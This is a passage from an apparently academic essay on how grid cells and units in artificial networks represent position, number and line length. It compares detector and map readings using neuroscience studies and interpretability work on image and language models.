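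Stensola and colleagues (2012) recorded up to 186 grid cells in a single rat and found that the cells fell into a few discrete modules, each with its own spacing. Each module's spacing is about 1.4 times that of the next smaller one. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) gives a range of 1.2 to 1.5 for this ratio. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a module contains thousands of cells, whose phases cover the possible range evenly.

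### Ten places for one cell

If a grid cell has a spacing of 50 cm, each firing place takes up $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\times 0.5^2 \approx 0.22$ square metres of lattice, so the cell fires at about ten places in a square box with sides of 1.5 m. As a detector of place, it would only narrow the rat's position to one of those ten places, which is little help for finding its nest.

Recording more cells from the same module doesn't remove the ambiguity, because every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate when the rat moves exactly one spacing along a row of the lattice. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) models this with idealised cells, whose joint activity repeats in each hexagonal tile of the floor.

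Dorrell and Whittington regard the shared spacing and orientation of cells in a module as a glaring flaw if the code's only purpose is to specify position. Turning or rescaling the lattices of individual cells would usually give a better code, because one cell's response could then distinguish places where another responds identically. They also review theories in which the brain optimizes its code only for accuracy, within its resource limits. Many of these theories predict place cells. Others predict hexagonal grids, but with lattices in two groups about 30° apart, which nobody has found in real modules. The shared spacing and orientation therefore need another explanation, and Dorrell and Whittington think they make the code easy to update when the animal moves.

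### A track with periods of 3, 4 and 5

Imagine a straight track with positions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, one step apart. One module has three cells that fire in turn as the animal walks, so the remainder after dividing the position by 3 determines which cell is active. Two other modules work the same way, with four and five cells.

| | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 17 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
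| One step forward, position 18 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Position 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code of 40 minus code of 17 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

No two positions from 0 to 59 have the same code, because no two of the numbers 3, 4 and 5 share a factor greater than 1, and 3 × 4 × 5 = 60. Position 60 has the same code as position 0. Twelve cells therefore distinguish 60 positions, which would take 60 cells if each stood for one position. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) compared grid cells to number systems of this kind in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*.

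To update the code after a step, each module shifts its activity by one cell, wrapping from the last cell to the first. The modules update independently, whereas in decimal notation going from 19 to 20 requires a carry from one column to the next.

Dorrell and Whittington compare this with a population in which each cell fires at several irregularly scattered places. Knowing that one such cell is active and that the animal has stepped north would not determine which cell should fire next, so the brain would have to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells. In a grid module, the active cell and the movement are enough. If $g(x)$ is the pattern of activity at position $x$, a code that is easy to update satisfies

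$$g(x+\Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x)$$

where the matrix $W$ depends on the movement $\Delta x$ but not on $x$. For one step in the module of five, $W$ is just the rule "pass activity to the next cell", and it is the same everywhere on the track. This is the sort of uniform treatment that Shea requires when he asks for systematic sensitivity.

The last row of the table compares positions 17 and 40. Subtracting the code of 17 from the code of 40 in each module separately, and adding the period where the result is negative, gives (2, 3, 3), the code of 23, which is the distance between them. An animal at 17 that remembered the code of its nest at 40 could therefore work out how far to go, even on a stretch it had never walked. Going back from 40 to 17 gives (1, 1, 2), which stands for both 37 steps forwards and 23 steps backwards, so the animal needs to know that the goal is less than 30 steps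 away. Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015) modelled circuits that could do such subtractions in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, but a model only shows that neurons could do it.

Real modules are less tidy than this. Their phases are two-dimensional and continuous, many cells with similar phases fire at once, and the firing is noisy. Their spacings are not whole numbers, and noise makes distant places easy to confuse long before the combined code repeats. Two modules with spacings of 50 and 70 cm first return to their starting phases together after 350 cm. But after 145 cm, one is 5 cm short of its starting phase and the other is 5 cm past it, so a brain that can't distinguish phases 5 cm apart would confuse that place with the starting point. The range of the real code therefore depends on how precisely the brain can read each module.

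### Relations within a module and across modules

In the example, the difference in phase between two cells in a module corresponds to a movement, while the combination of cells active across modules corresponds to a place. An animal could use one of these relations without the other.

A later cell could recognise position 17 by taking input from the cells for 2, 1 and 2 in their respective modules and firing only when all three are active. It needs a threshold because position 37 would activate two of the three. Dorrell and Whittington make the general point that a simple weighted sum can't pick out a place from such a code. A cell wired this way would behave like a place cell, and it would work equally well if we shuffled the order of the cells within every module but kept their connections to it. The three grid cells serve here as detectors of repeating conditions. Stepping and subtracting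 depend on the order of the cells, so both would fail after the shuffle.

The exchange test on the eight orientation cells also applies to grid modules. In the module of five, suppose we exchange the inputs and outgoing labels of the cells for phases 2 and 4 but leave the connections between cells as they were. When the animal is at position 17, the code is still (2, 1, 2). After one step, the module of five passes its activity to the cell for phase 0 instead of phase 3, and the code becomes (0, 2, 0), which is position 30, so one step has moved the estimate by 13. No published experiment on grid cells has made this exchange.

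For the relation across modules, theorists have proposed two kinds of readout. In the combinatorial proposal, the modules are equal partners, as in the example with 3, 4 and 5, and the range of the code can far exceed the largest spacing. In the nested proposal, the largest spacing covers the whole area of interest and each smaller module refines the estimate. Stemmler, Mathis and Herz (2015) describe a readout of the second kind in *Connecting Multiple Spatial Scales to Decode the Population Activity of Grid Cells*. Take an animal at 53 cm on an 80 cm track, with modules whose periods are 80, 40 and 20 cm (the numbers are invented):

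| Period | Phase, with its uncertainty | Places that fit this phase | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 53 ± 10 | 43–63 | 43–63 |
| 40 cm | 13 ± 5 | 8–18 or 48–58 | 48–58 |
| 20 cm | 13 ± 2.5 | near 13, 33, 53 or 73 | 50.5–55.5 |

The proposals differ most in how a module's error affects the estimate. If the smallest nested module is wrong by 3 cm, the estimate is wrong by 3 cm. If the module of three in the combinatorial example slips by one cell, (2, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2), and the estimate jumps from 17 to 57. An animal that stays within a small part of the code's range could detect such a slip. For example, if it never leaves positions 0 to 11, no single slip turns the code for one of those positions into the code for another. Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) argued that the brain could use the spare capacity of grid cells to correct errors in roughly this way.

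Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015) worked out which nested arrangement needs the fewest neurons for a given precision. For realistic neurons, they predicted a constant ratio of 1.4 to 1.7 between the spacings of successive modules, and the observed ratio is near the lower end of that range. This supports the nested view only moderately, because a combinatorial code also works with spacings in that ratio.

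A combinatorial readout also needs the modules to stay coordinated, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Stensola and colleagues found that modules could respond independently when the shape of the environment changed. But *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated* (2022) reports recordings in darkness, when the position implied by the grid cells drifted far from the rat's true position. The modules drifted together, so their combined activity still corresponded to a single position, even if it was the wrong one. Either readout would benefit from this coordination, and the experiments don't show which one the rest of the brain uses.

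### Phase relations that outlast the room

In an attractor network, the connections between grid cells should keep the relations between their firing fixed, even in a new room. If the cells were separate detectors, each one's firing could change independently. In 2009, *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* described proof of attractor networks in the brain as elusive and proposed correlations between grid cells as a practical test.

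Yoon and colleagues (2013) found that when a change of environment altered the spacing or orientation of individual grids, the phase differences between cells in a module stayed almost the same. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* (2024) reports a similar result for 747 grid cells in 35 modules from four animals. Individual cells changed where they fired between blocks of trials, but cells that had tended to fire together still did, so each module in effect produced the same set of activity patterns at different locations.

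That set of patterns should form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A module returns to its starting pattern when the animal moves one spacing along a row of the lattice, or one spacing along a row at 60° to the first. Each pattern should therefore correspond to a point in one repeating tile of the lattice. Opposite sides of the tile have the same patterns, so gluing them together gives the torus.

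Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for the torus in recordings of 7,671 neurons from three rats. They identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each, and analysed the cells that weren't also tuned to direction. They treated the activity at each moment as a point in a simplified activity space, drew a ball around each point, and enlarged the balls until they merged. Holes that persist through much of this growth reveal the overall shape. A torus should give one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity, and all six modules did. In 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, no feature lasted as long as these did.

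The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wheel with four spokes, which distorted the grids. The torus remained, and nearly every cell kept its place on it. When the researchers aligned the axes separately for each environment, a cell's place on the torus moved by about 32° on average, compared with about 136° after shuffling. In the open box, position on the torus predicted firing better than the rat's position on the floor did in five of the six modules.

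Tuning alone could produce some of these results. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024) notes that we should expect a torus from the symmetry of grid maps, much as we get a loop from smoothly tuned orientation cells. In its simulations, connections along one dimension were enough to align the grids and produce a torus, so we can't infer the shape of the wiring from the shape of the activity. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that shifting spikes by 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus in real recordings but left the hexagonal firing maps largely intact. They also produced a torus from simulated cells that didn't interact, provided the cells fired with the right rhythm, so a torus in a foraging rat is compatible with a set of detectors.

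Sleep is a better test, as it was for head direction. Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The cells' positions on the torus during sleep correlated with their positions on it in the open box (about 0.8 on average in each sleep state). Two modules showed no torus in slow-wave sleep. In one of them, the torus appeared when the researchers analysed only cells that tended to fire in bursts. The other had few cells. Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections within the grid-cell network maintain this order, although they say inputs from elsewhere may contribute.

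The connections also seem to have the arrangement needed for updating. Some cells in the deeper neighbouring layer fire on a grid pattern only when the animal faces a particular way, and they could move the activity of a module as the shifter cells move the fly's bump. Dorrell and Whittington cite the 2025 study of left–right theta sweeps, which estimated connections from spike timing and found that these direction-sensitive cells tend to excite grid cells whose lattices lie further along in the preferred direction. This is good evidence that phase differences within a module affect the cells' activity, because the effect of the connections depends on those differences. It does not show whether the animal's behaviour depends on this effect.

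### Disrupting the grid

Gil and colleagues (2018) deleted a type of glutamate receptor from the entorhinal cortex and nearby regions of mice. According to Dorrell and Whittington, this disrupted grid cells but left other spatially tuned cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration, which is tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Earlier lesion experiments were less precise because they also destroyed head-direction cells and other cells in the region.

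Studies of mice with Alzheimer-like disease agree but are harder to interpret. *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* (2022) describes a task in which mice left a refuge, found a food pellet in complete darkness and had to return. Healthy adult mice first touched the wall at the refuge 57% of the time, and diseased adults 29%. However, the researchers had recorded the disrupted grid cells in other mice, and the disease affects more than grid cells. *Impaired speed encoding and grid cell periodicity in a mouse model* (2020) reports an almost complete breakdown of grid firing in another disease model. Earlier studies had still found place cells in that model, so place cells can keep some spatial tuning without regular grids.

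Disrupting grid cells, like silencing the fly's compass neurons, can't show whether the brain used the relations between the cells. Natural variation in a healthy animal is more informative. Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, trained mice to stop at a rewarded place on a virtual track. Sometimes the grid pattern stayed fixed to the track, and at other times it depended only on the distance run, regardless of position on the track. When a visible cue marked the reward, the mice did about as well in either state. Without the cue, they did better when the grid was fixed to the track.

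*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) comes closer to showing that mice use the grid code. Mice had to find their way home using self-motion cues. Within a single trial, a grid pattern could shift to line up with an object that mattered for the task. The direction of movement implied by the grid cells also drifted, and the drift predicted the direction in which the mouse set off for home. We should expect this if the mouse steers by the grid code. But the head-direction cells may have drifted first, causing both the drift in the grid cells and the mouse's error. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by shifting a module's activity directly, without changing the head-direction cells, and checking whether the mouse misses its nest by the corresponding distance.

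Light also affects grid cells more than we would expect if they were pure path integrators. Hafting and colleagues saw grids persist in rats after the lights went out. Chen, Manson and colleagues (2016), in *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing*, found that darkness disrupted the grids of mice even when their head-direction cells were working almost normally. Averaging may explain part of this disruption. A firing map combines many minutes of running, so if the whole module drifts, the map will look blurred even though the phase relations between cells are intact. The difference matters less to the animal, because a module that has drifted by 40 cm still leads it to the wrong place.

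### Stretched grids and the idea of a ruler

Because grids are so regular, many neuroscientists have taken them to be the brain's metric, a ruler for distances on the floor. One precise version of the idea appears in *Hexagons all the way down*, which treats a module as a map that preserves short distances. The distance between two activity patterns should then be proportional to the distance between two nearby places:

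$$\lVert g(x+\Delta x)-g(x)\rVert \approx s\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert$$

for small movements $\Delta x$ and a constant $s$. This can hold only locally. Two places one spacing apart have identical patterns, so the distance between their patterns is zero. A brain that measured longer distances would have to count spacings or combine modules.

Real grids also bend and stretch. Krupic and colleagues (2015) found that grids lose their symmetry in a trapezoidal enclosure, and Stensola and colleagues (2015) reported that grids in square boxes can be sheared along a wall. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats exploring a 3D volumetric space* (2021) reports that the places where grid cells fired formed no regular lattice when rats climbed through a three-dimensional frame. Ginosar and colleagues (2023), in *Are grid cells used for navigation?*, concluded from such evidence that grids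 can't be a single metric for all space. They suggest instead that grid cells measure distances close to the animal, or distances in a space shaped by what matters to it, or that the distortions themselves mark important places.

Gardner and colleagues found that the torus stays the same when the grid pattern is irregular. On their view, the code is intact and only its fit to the floor has changed. In Shea's terms, the relations between vehicles are preserved, but some of them correspond to the wrong distances.

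So a stretched grid is a natural version of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test, in which an experimenter worsens the match between a representation and what it represents, then checks whether performance gets worse. Suppose the spacing is 60 cm in part of a room, but the rat's brain treats every spacing as 50 cm. If the rat walks 300 cm there, it crosses five spacings and should behave as if it had walked 250 cm. If it judges the distance correctly, it either isn't using the grid to measure distance or is correcting for the stretch.

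Bellmund and colleagues (2020) looked for such errors in people who learnt the positions of objects in a virtual trapezoid and a virtual square. Memory for positions was worse in the trapezoid, especially in its narrow part, and distance judgements were biased as a model of distorted grids predicted. But they didn't record grid cells, and the walls could have distorted memory in some other way. The result makes a metric role for grid cells more plausible but doesn't establish it. It helps decide between the detector and map views only if the errors follow specifically from the phase relations.

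### Networks that learn to keep track of position

Researchers have also tried to explain grid cells by training artificial networks on path integration, the job that grid cells are supposed to do. Usually, a recurrent network, whose units feed back on one another, receives a starting position and a stream of velocities in a simulated arena and learns to output its current position. Two 2018 papers, one by Cueva and Wei and the other by Banino and colleagues, reported that grid-like units appeared in such networks. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), say that networks develop hexagonal grids if they learn path integration with firing rates that can't be negative. If training on path integration reliably produced grids, that would be a good reason to think grids are for path integration.

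Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures and settings. Most learnt to estimate position to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit that looked like a grid cell. Whether grids formed depended on how the researchers trained the network to represent position in its output. Networks that output plain coordinates didn't form grids, and those whose output units each had a simple bump of activity around one place did so only when the researchers added further constraints. Grids appeared when each output unit had a central bump surrounded by a ring of suppression, with particular widths and heights. Real place cells don't have this ring. The bump width that the researchers chose also set the spacing of the grids, and almost every network formed only one module.

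Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that their theory had already predicted which networks would form grids. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this theory is about the outputs the network has to match, not path integration. They noted that simple networks with no velocity input also formed grid-like units when they had to reproduce the same outputs. Newer code from Sorscher's group produced square lattices with plain bumps, but the lattices disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout (the random silencing of units during training), even though the network still tracked position well. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, had found grid-like units in networks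 that did non-spatial tasks, which also weakens the inference from grids to path integration.

Despite the tone of the exchange, both groups hold that the form of the output matters. Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the need for careful settings a decisive objection, because a brain might use those settings. They are more troubled that real place cells lack the ring of suppression. They also point out that with the special outputs alone, the hexagonal lattices have mismatched orientations, whereas networks that must also integrate movements form lattices that line up as in a real module. Path integration may therefore better explain why the grids in a module share an orientation than why they are hexagonal.

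Later networks have come closer to reproducing the brain's multiple modules. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues obtained more than one module by dropping the place-cell outputs and training the network directly to keep different positions distinct and represent short distances in proportion, while limiting its activity. Dorrell and Whittington attribute the difference between one module and several to what training rewards. If training keeps rewarding the network for separating positions it already distinguishes well, the network settles on one module. If the reward stops once two positions are clearly distinct, training instead improves the pairs the network still confuses, and a combination of modules helps with that.

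Researchers can switch off any units they choose in an artificial network, which is very difficult in an animal. Some of these trained networks could still integrate movements after researchers switched off their grid-like units. Integration depended on other units, whose activity forms stripes across the arena. Dorrell and Whittington report an explanation in which the network splits movement across the floor into two directions and tracks each with its own ring of striped units. In this account, the grid-like units arise from the striped ones because the training rewards them. A researcher who looked only for grid-like firing maps in these networks would have mistaken the grid-like units for the path integrator.

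## Populations of units in artificial networks

In an artificial network, researchers can read and change the strength of every connection. They can therefore find out what later stages do with a tuned population, which remains uncertain for most populations in the brain.

### Curve detectors in an image network

Google researchers trained the network InceptionV1 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Nobody trained it to find curves, but Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found ten units in one early layer that each respond most to curved edges bulging in a particular direction. When they rotated photographs that excited one unit, its response faded and the unit with the next preferred direction began to respond. The ten bell-shaped tuning curves cover most of the circle, and units that respond to arcs in two directions partly fill the two large gaps.

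The units are good detectors by the usual standards. When they responded strongly, the image reliably contained a curve, whatever its brightness, texture or colour. Drawings of suitable arcs raised the response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. The units are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could alter the response by several standard deviations.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, examined the connections to these units from simpler curve units in the layer before. An earlier unit excites later units that prefer the same direction and inhibits those that prefer the opposite one. If $T$ turns the preferred directions of two units $a$ and $b$ by the same angle, the weight between them stays about the same:

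$$W_{a\to b} \approx W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

The weights therefore depend on the difference between the preferred directions, and the spatial pattern of the weights also rotates. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, following the rules they had found, and its units responded much like the learned ones.

In visual cortex, similar connections between cells were the best candidate for an exploited relation. The case for InceptionV1 is weaker because units in the same layer don't connect to one another. If we exchange two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. In the eight-cell example, by contrast, exchanging inputs and labels ruined the updating of a remembered tilt because the connections between cells stayed where they were. The regularity in InceptionV1's weights probably arises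 because a curve in a photograph is still a curve when it is rotated.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how later layers combine the curve units into detectors for circles and spirals. A circle unit adds up evidence for an upward bulge at the top, a rightward bulge on the right, and so on. It has a fixed weight for each input and doesn't compare one pattern of curve activity with another. In Shea's terms, the curve units are an organised family, but nothing in these circuits makes them a structural representation.

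Many units are harder to label than the curve units. Olah and colleagues found a unit in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because of units like this, researchers often study directions in activity space, which combine many units, instead of single units.

### Directions and circles in language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current models are transformers, which keep a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Each layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. The list is a point in an activity space, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the list's numbers. If a direction $d$ of length 1 carries a variable, the amount of that variable in a list $x$ is the weighted sum $x\cdot d$.

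One direction can represent a quantity that runs from low to high, such as the year of an event. It is less suited to the days of the week, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Two directions can represent the week without a break by placing each day at its own angle on a circle.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles for days and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is":

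| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

In the two more capable models, the researchers replaced only the activity in the plane of the circle with the point for a different day or month. This changed the answers almost as much as replacing all the activity in that layer for the same word.

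GPT-2 also had the circles, though it couldn't do calendar arithmetic. Baker and colleagues describe this gap between information that a system could use and information that it does use. Researchers often treat information as usable if a simple weighted sum can extract it. By that standard, GPT-2's circles were usable for the arithmetic, but its answers provide no evidence that it used them.

The replacement experiment shows that the other two models use activity in the plane of the circle, but not that they use the order of the days around it. A model that had memorised all 49 answers would also give wrong answers if someone replaced the point for Monday with the point for Thursday. To decide between these possibilities, we need to know how the model calculates the answer.

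### Adding by turning

Put the months on a circle at 30° intervals, with month 12 at 0°. To find the month seven months after September, turn from 270° by another 210°. This gives 480°, which is the same as 120°, the position of April. A network that stores the cosine and sine of each angle can do this with multiplication and addition:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

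$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For September and a shift of seven months, these formulas give −0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of April. The network can then score each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. April scores 1, but March and May both score 0.87, so a little noise could cause an error. Adding the scores from a second circle that turns five times as fast widens the gap. April then scores 2, and the next-highest months, February and June, score 1.

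Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method by analysing the weights of a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). Removing the few frequencies the network depended on ruined its answers, whereas removing the others did no harm.

The exchange test shows what such an algorithm relies on. Suppose we swap the points for April and September in both the input and the output, but keep the rule for turning. September is now at 120°, so adding seven months by turning 210° leads to 330°, which is November instead of April. A list of memorised sums would survive the swap, because every label still goes with the right entry. Adding by turning fails because the angle between two points no longer matches the number of months between them. That match is an exploited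 relation, provided that training has stabilised correct addition.

But a researcher who saw only the circles couldn't tell whether a network used this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that some networks trained on the same kind of task average the two points. Averaging 270° and 210° gives 240°, and the later stages in effect double this angle to get 120°. Opposite points cancel, as opposite arrows do in a population vector.

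Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied ordinary sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three general-purpose language models. GPT-J answered about 80% correctly, Pythia 6.9B about 77% and Llama 3.1 8B about 98%. Each number's activity fitted a spiral, with one straight direction for size and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Turning on each circle gives part of the answer to 47 + 38:

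| Period | Angle for 47 | Angle for 38 | Sum of angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 85 or 185 |

The straight direction distinguishes 85 from 185. The circle with period 100 could give the last two digits by itself, but it separates neighbouring numbers by only 3.6°. The circles with shorter periods therefore make the answer more reliable, much as grid modules with smaller spacing refine an estimate of position.

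To test whether the spiral matters, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activity with the activity that the fitted spiral predicts. This produced much of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activity. Activity just before the answer also fitted a spiral for the sum. The evidence was stronger for GPT-J than for Llama, and they didn't establish exactly how the layers carry out the turn. The claim that networks exploit this relation is therefore well supported for the small network, where researchers have worked out the whole calculation, and plausible for the larger ones.

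### Counting characters to the end of a line

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width, so a model that predicts the next token must sometimes predict a line break. Its input is a sequence of token ID numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token contains or how wide the lines are. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

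In their main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The most likely next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so the correct prediction is a line break. When the researchers wrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

They found ten features whose activity depended on the number of characters since the last line break. In this kind of work, a feature is a direction that an automatic method has picked out. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. All ten had smooth tuning curves, which got wider as the count rose. The researchers compare the features to place cells on a straight track.

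They also averaged the activity in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A weighted sum of the activity still predicted the count very well ($R^2$ = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), much as height alone identifies each step of a spiral staircase.

The researchers ran two tests of whether the curve affects the model's predictions. When they deleted the six-dimensional part of the activity, predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break but hardly changed elsewhere. In the aluminum example, they replaced the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other character counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

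### How attention compares two counts

A model needs the line's width as well as the count. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model encodes the width on line-break tokens, in a second curve. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, compare the count with the width. For each token, a head transforms that token's activity and the activity of every earlier token, then multiplies the results to get a score for each pair. It copies most from the earlier tokens with the highest scores. Comparing two activity patterns is therefore an ordinary step in a transformer, whereas the curve circuits in InceptionV1 only add up weighted inputs.

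The heads that detect the end of a line turn one curve relative to the other. In a simplified example where each character corresponds to 2° on a circle, a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that turns the count by 16° makes the two line up when eight characters remain. The same turn works for a count of 72 in a line of 80. If the model stored both numbers on a straight line, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 in a line of 50 would then score 2,100, but a count of 30 in a line of 80 would score 2,400, although that line has 50 characters left.

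Before the head transforms the directions for count and width, the best-matched pair has a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 (1 means identical directions). Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1, and the best match occurs when the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

The extra dimensions make the comparison more precise. On the 2° circle, a mismatch of 12 characters still gives a similarity of 0.91. A second circle that turns 10° per character gives −0.5 for the same mismatch, so the average of the two falls to about 0.2. But the second circle completes a full turn after 36 characters, and at that mismatch the average rises again to about 0.65. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar rebound, which they call ringing, in Claude. They argue that it is the best compromise when many positions must remain distinguishable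 in a few dimensions.

Several heads use different offsets. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the other heads' outputs differ between these cases, so the sum differs too. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, though imperfectly on real text.

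The order of points along the two curves is a strong candidate for an exploited relation. Shea excludes relations that consist in a readout's reactions, but this order exists before the head acts, even if the curves line up only because of the head's weights. In six dimensions, the transformation is a matrix with 36 adjustable numbers. If the counts were in random order, 36 numbers would be far too few to match each of 150 counts with the right width. The same matrix works for nearly all of them because neighbouring counts have neighbouring points on both curves.

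Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to produce errors. Some of the heads that find the start of a line also respond to the characters @@, which mark a starting point in listings of changes to computer code. They inserted these characters into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended partly to the inserted characters, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. A few, mostly related to code, lowered it a lot and also tended to distract the heads. The error is easy to describe as a misrepresentation, in which the activity stands for a wrong position in the line and this leads to the wrong prediction.

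### Why a curve turns into a list of detectors

The ten count features came from a sparse dictionary, which learned ten million directions and rebuilds each activity pattern from a few of them. This method tends to break a curve into pieces, because varying the strength of a single direction produces only points on a straight ray from the origin.

Four directions at right angles can rebuild any point on a circle of radius 1 with at most two active at a time, but their strengths add up to as much as 1.41. Ten evenly spaced directions can do the same with strengths that add up to at most 1.05. Many dictionaries are trained to keep this total low, which favours the ten directions. Each of the ten then has a tuning curve that peaks at its preferred angle, even though the circle has no special points.

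The result for Claude fits this explanation. For most counts, two of the ten features were active, and the ten together rebuilt the averages for all 150 counts quite closely. The rebuilt curve had slight kinks near the ten feature directions. The same features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split into versions for different line widths. Their stability makes them useful, but it doesn't show that the model has ten separate detectors.

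The curve units in InceptionV1 raise the same difficulty. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a sparse dictionary found additional curve detectors in the gaps between known ones. These might be real detectors that the network spreads across several units, or extra points that the dictionary placed on a continuous ring. The list of features fits both readings, so a researcher has to examine what later layers do.

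Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show in a mathematical model that a dictionary can use so many directions to cover a few curves more finely that it misses rarer features. They leave open whether this happens in real dictionaries.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the list and the curve as two descriptions of one object. They needed the list in practice, because their first attempts without it failed. They hadn't known, for example, that the count and the width were separate variables. But the list is more complicated than the curve, since it describes the comparison of count and width as a large set of weights between pairs of features. They call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

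The curve is more informative than a list of pairwise weights for the dispute about detectors and maps. Such a list could describe a comparison in which every weight was arbitrary, so it doesn't explain why the weights for a count of 42 and a width of 50 resemble those for 72 and 80. The turn explains the resemblance and also predicts what should happen at counts and widths that nobody has tested.

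### Moving along the curve or straight across it

Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activity. If a variable lies on a circle, the same vector has different effects at different places. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at about 51°. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday's activity to Tuesday. Adding it to Thursday's activity, at about 154°, moves that activity back towards Wednesday, to about 136°, and makes it about 1.8 times as long. To get from Thursday to Friday, an experimenter has to rotate the activity by about 51° instead.

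The halfway point also depends on whether we move along the curve or in a straight line. Suppose, as before, that each character is worth 2° on a circle, and we move the activity for a count of 30 towards the activity for 120, which is on the opposite side. Moving halfway along the curve gives the activity for 75, but moving halfway along the straight line leads to the centre, which doesn't correspond to any count. With a dictionary, we could describe a point on the straight line as weak activity in both the detector for 30 and the detector for 120. This test is similar to stimulating two motion columns at once.

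If later layers use the curve, equal steps along it should change the model's behaviour smoothly, as if the count were rising by equal amounts. Steps along the straight line should have weak or unstable effects in the middle. The replacement experiment on Claude moved activity from one point on the curve to another, and the predictions changed as expected, but it didn't test the straight path for comparison. Engels and colleagues came closer by moving activity to points off the circle as well as on it. Their results suggested that the angle mainly determined the answer.

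Some relations do seem to be encoded as straight-line offsets. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) discusses an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) took the vector that a model added when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. Often the vector raised the rank of the right city without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. This is reasonable evidence that the offset between a country and its capital affects later processing. But the offset may work as a general instruction to name the capital, without the model comparing any two points.

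### Text, the world and what counts as success

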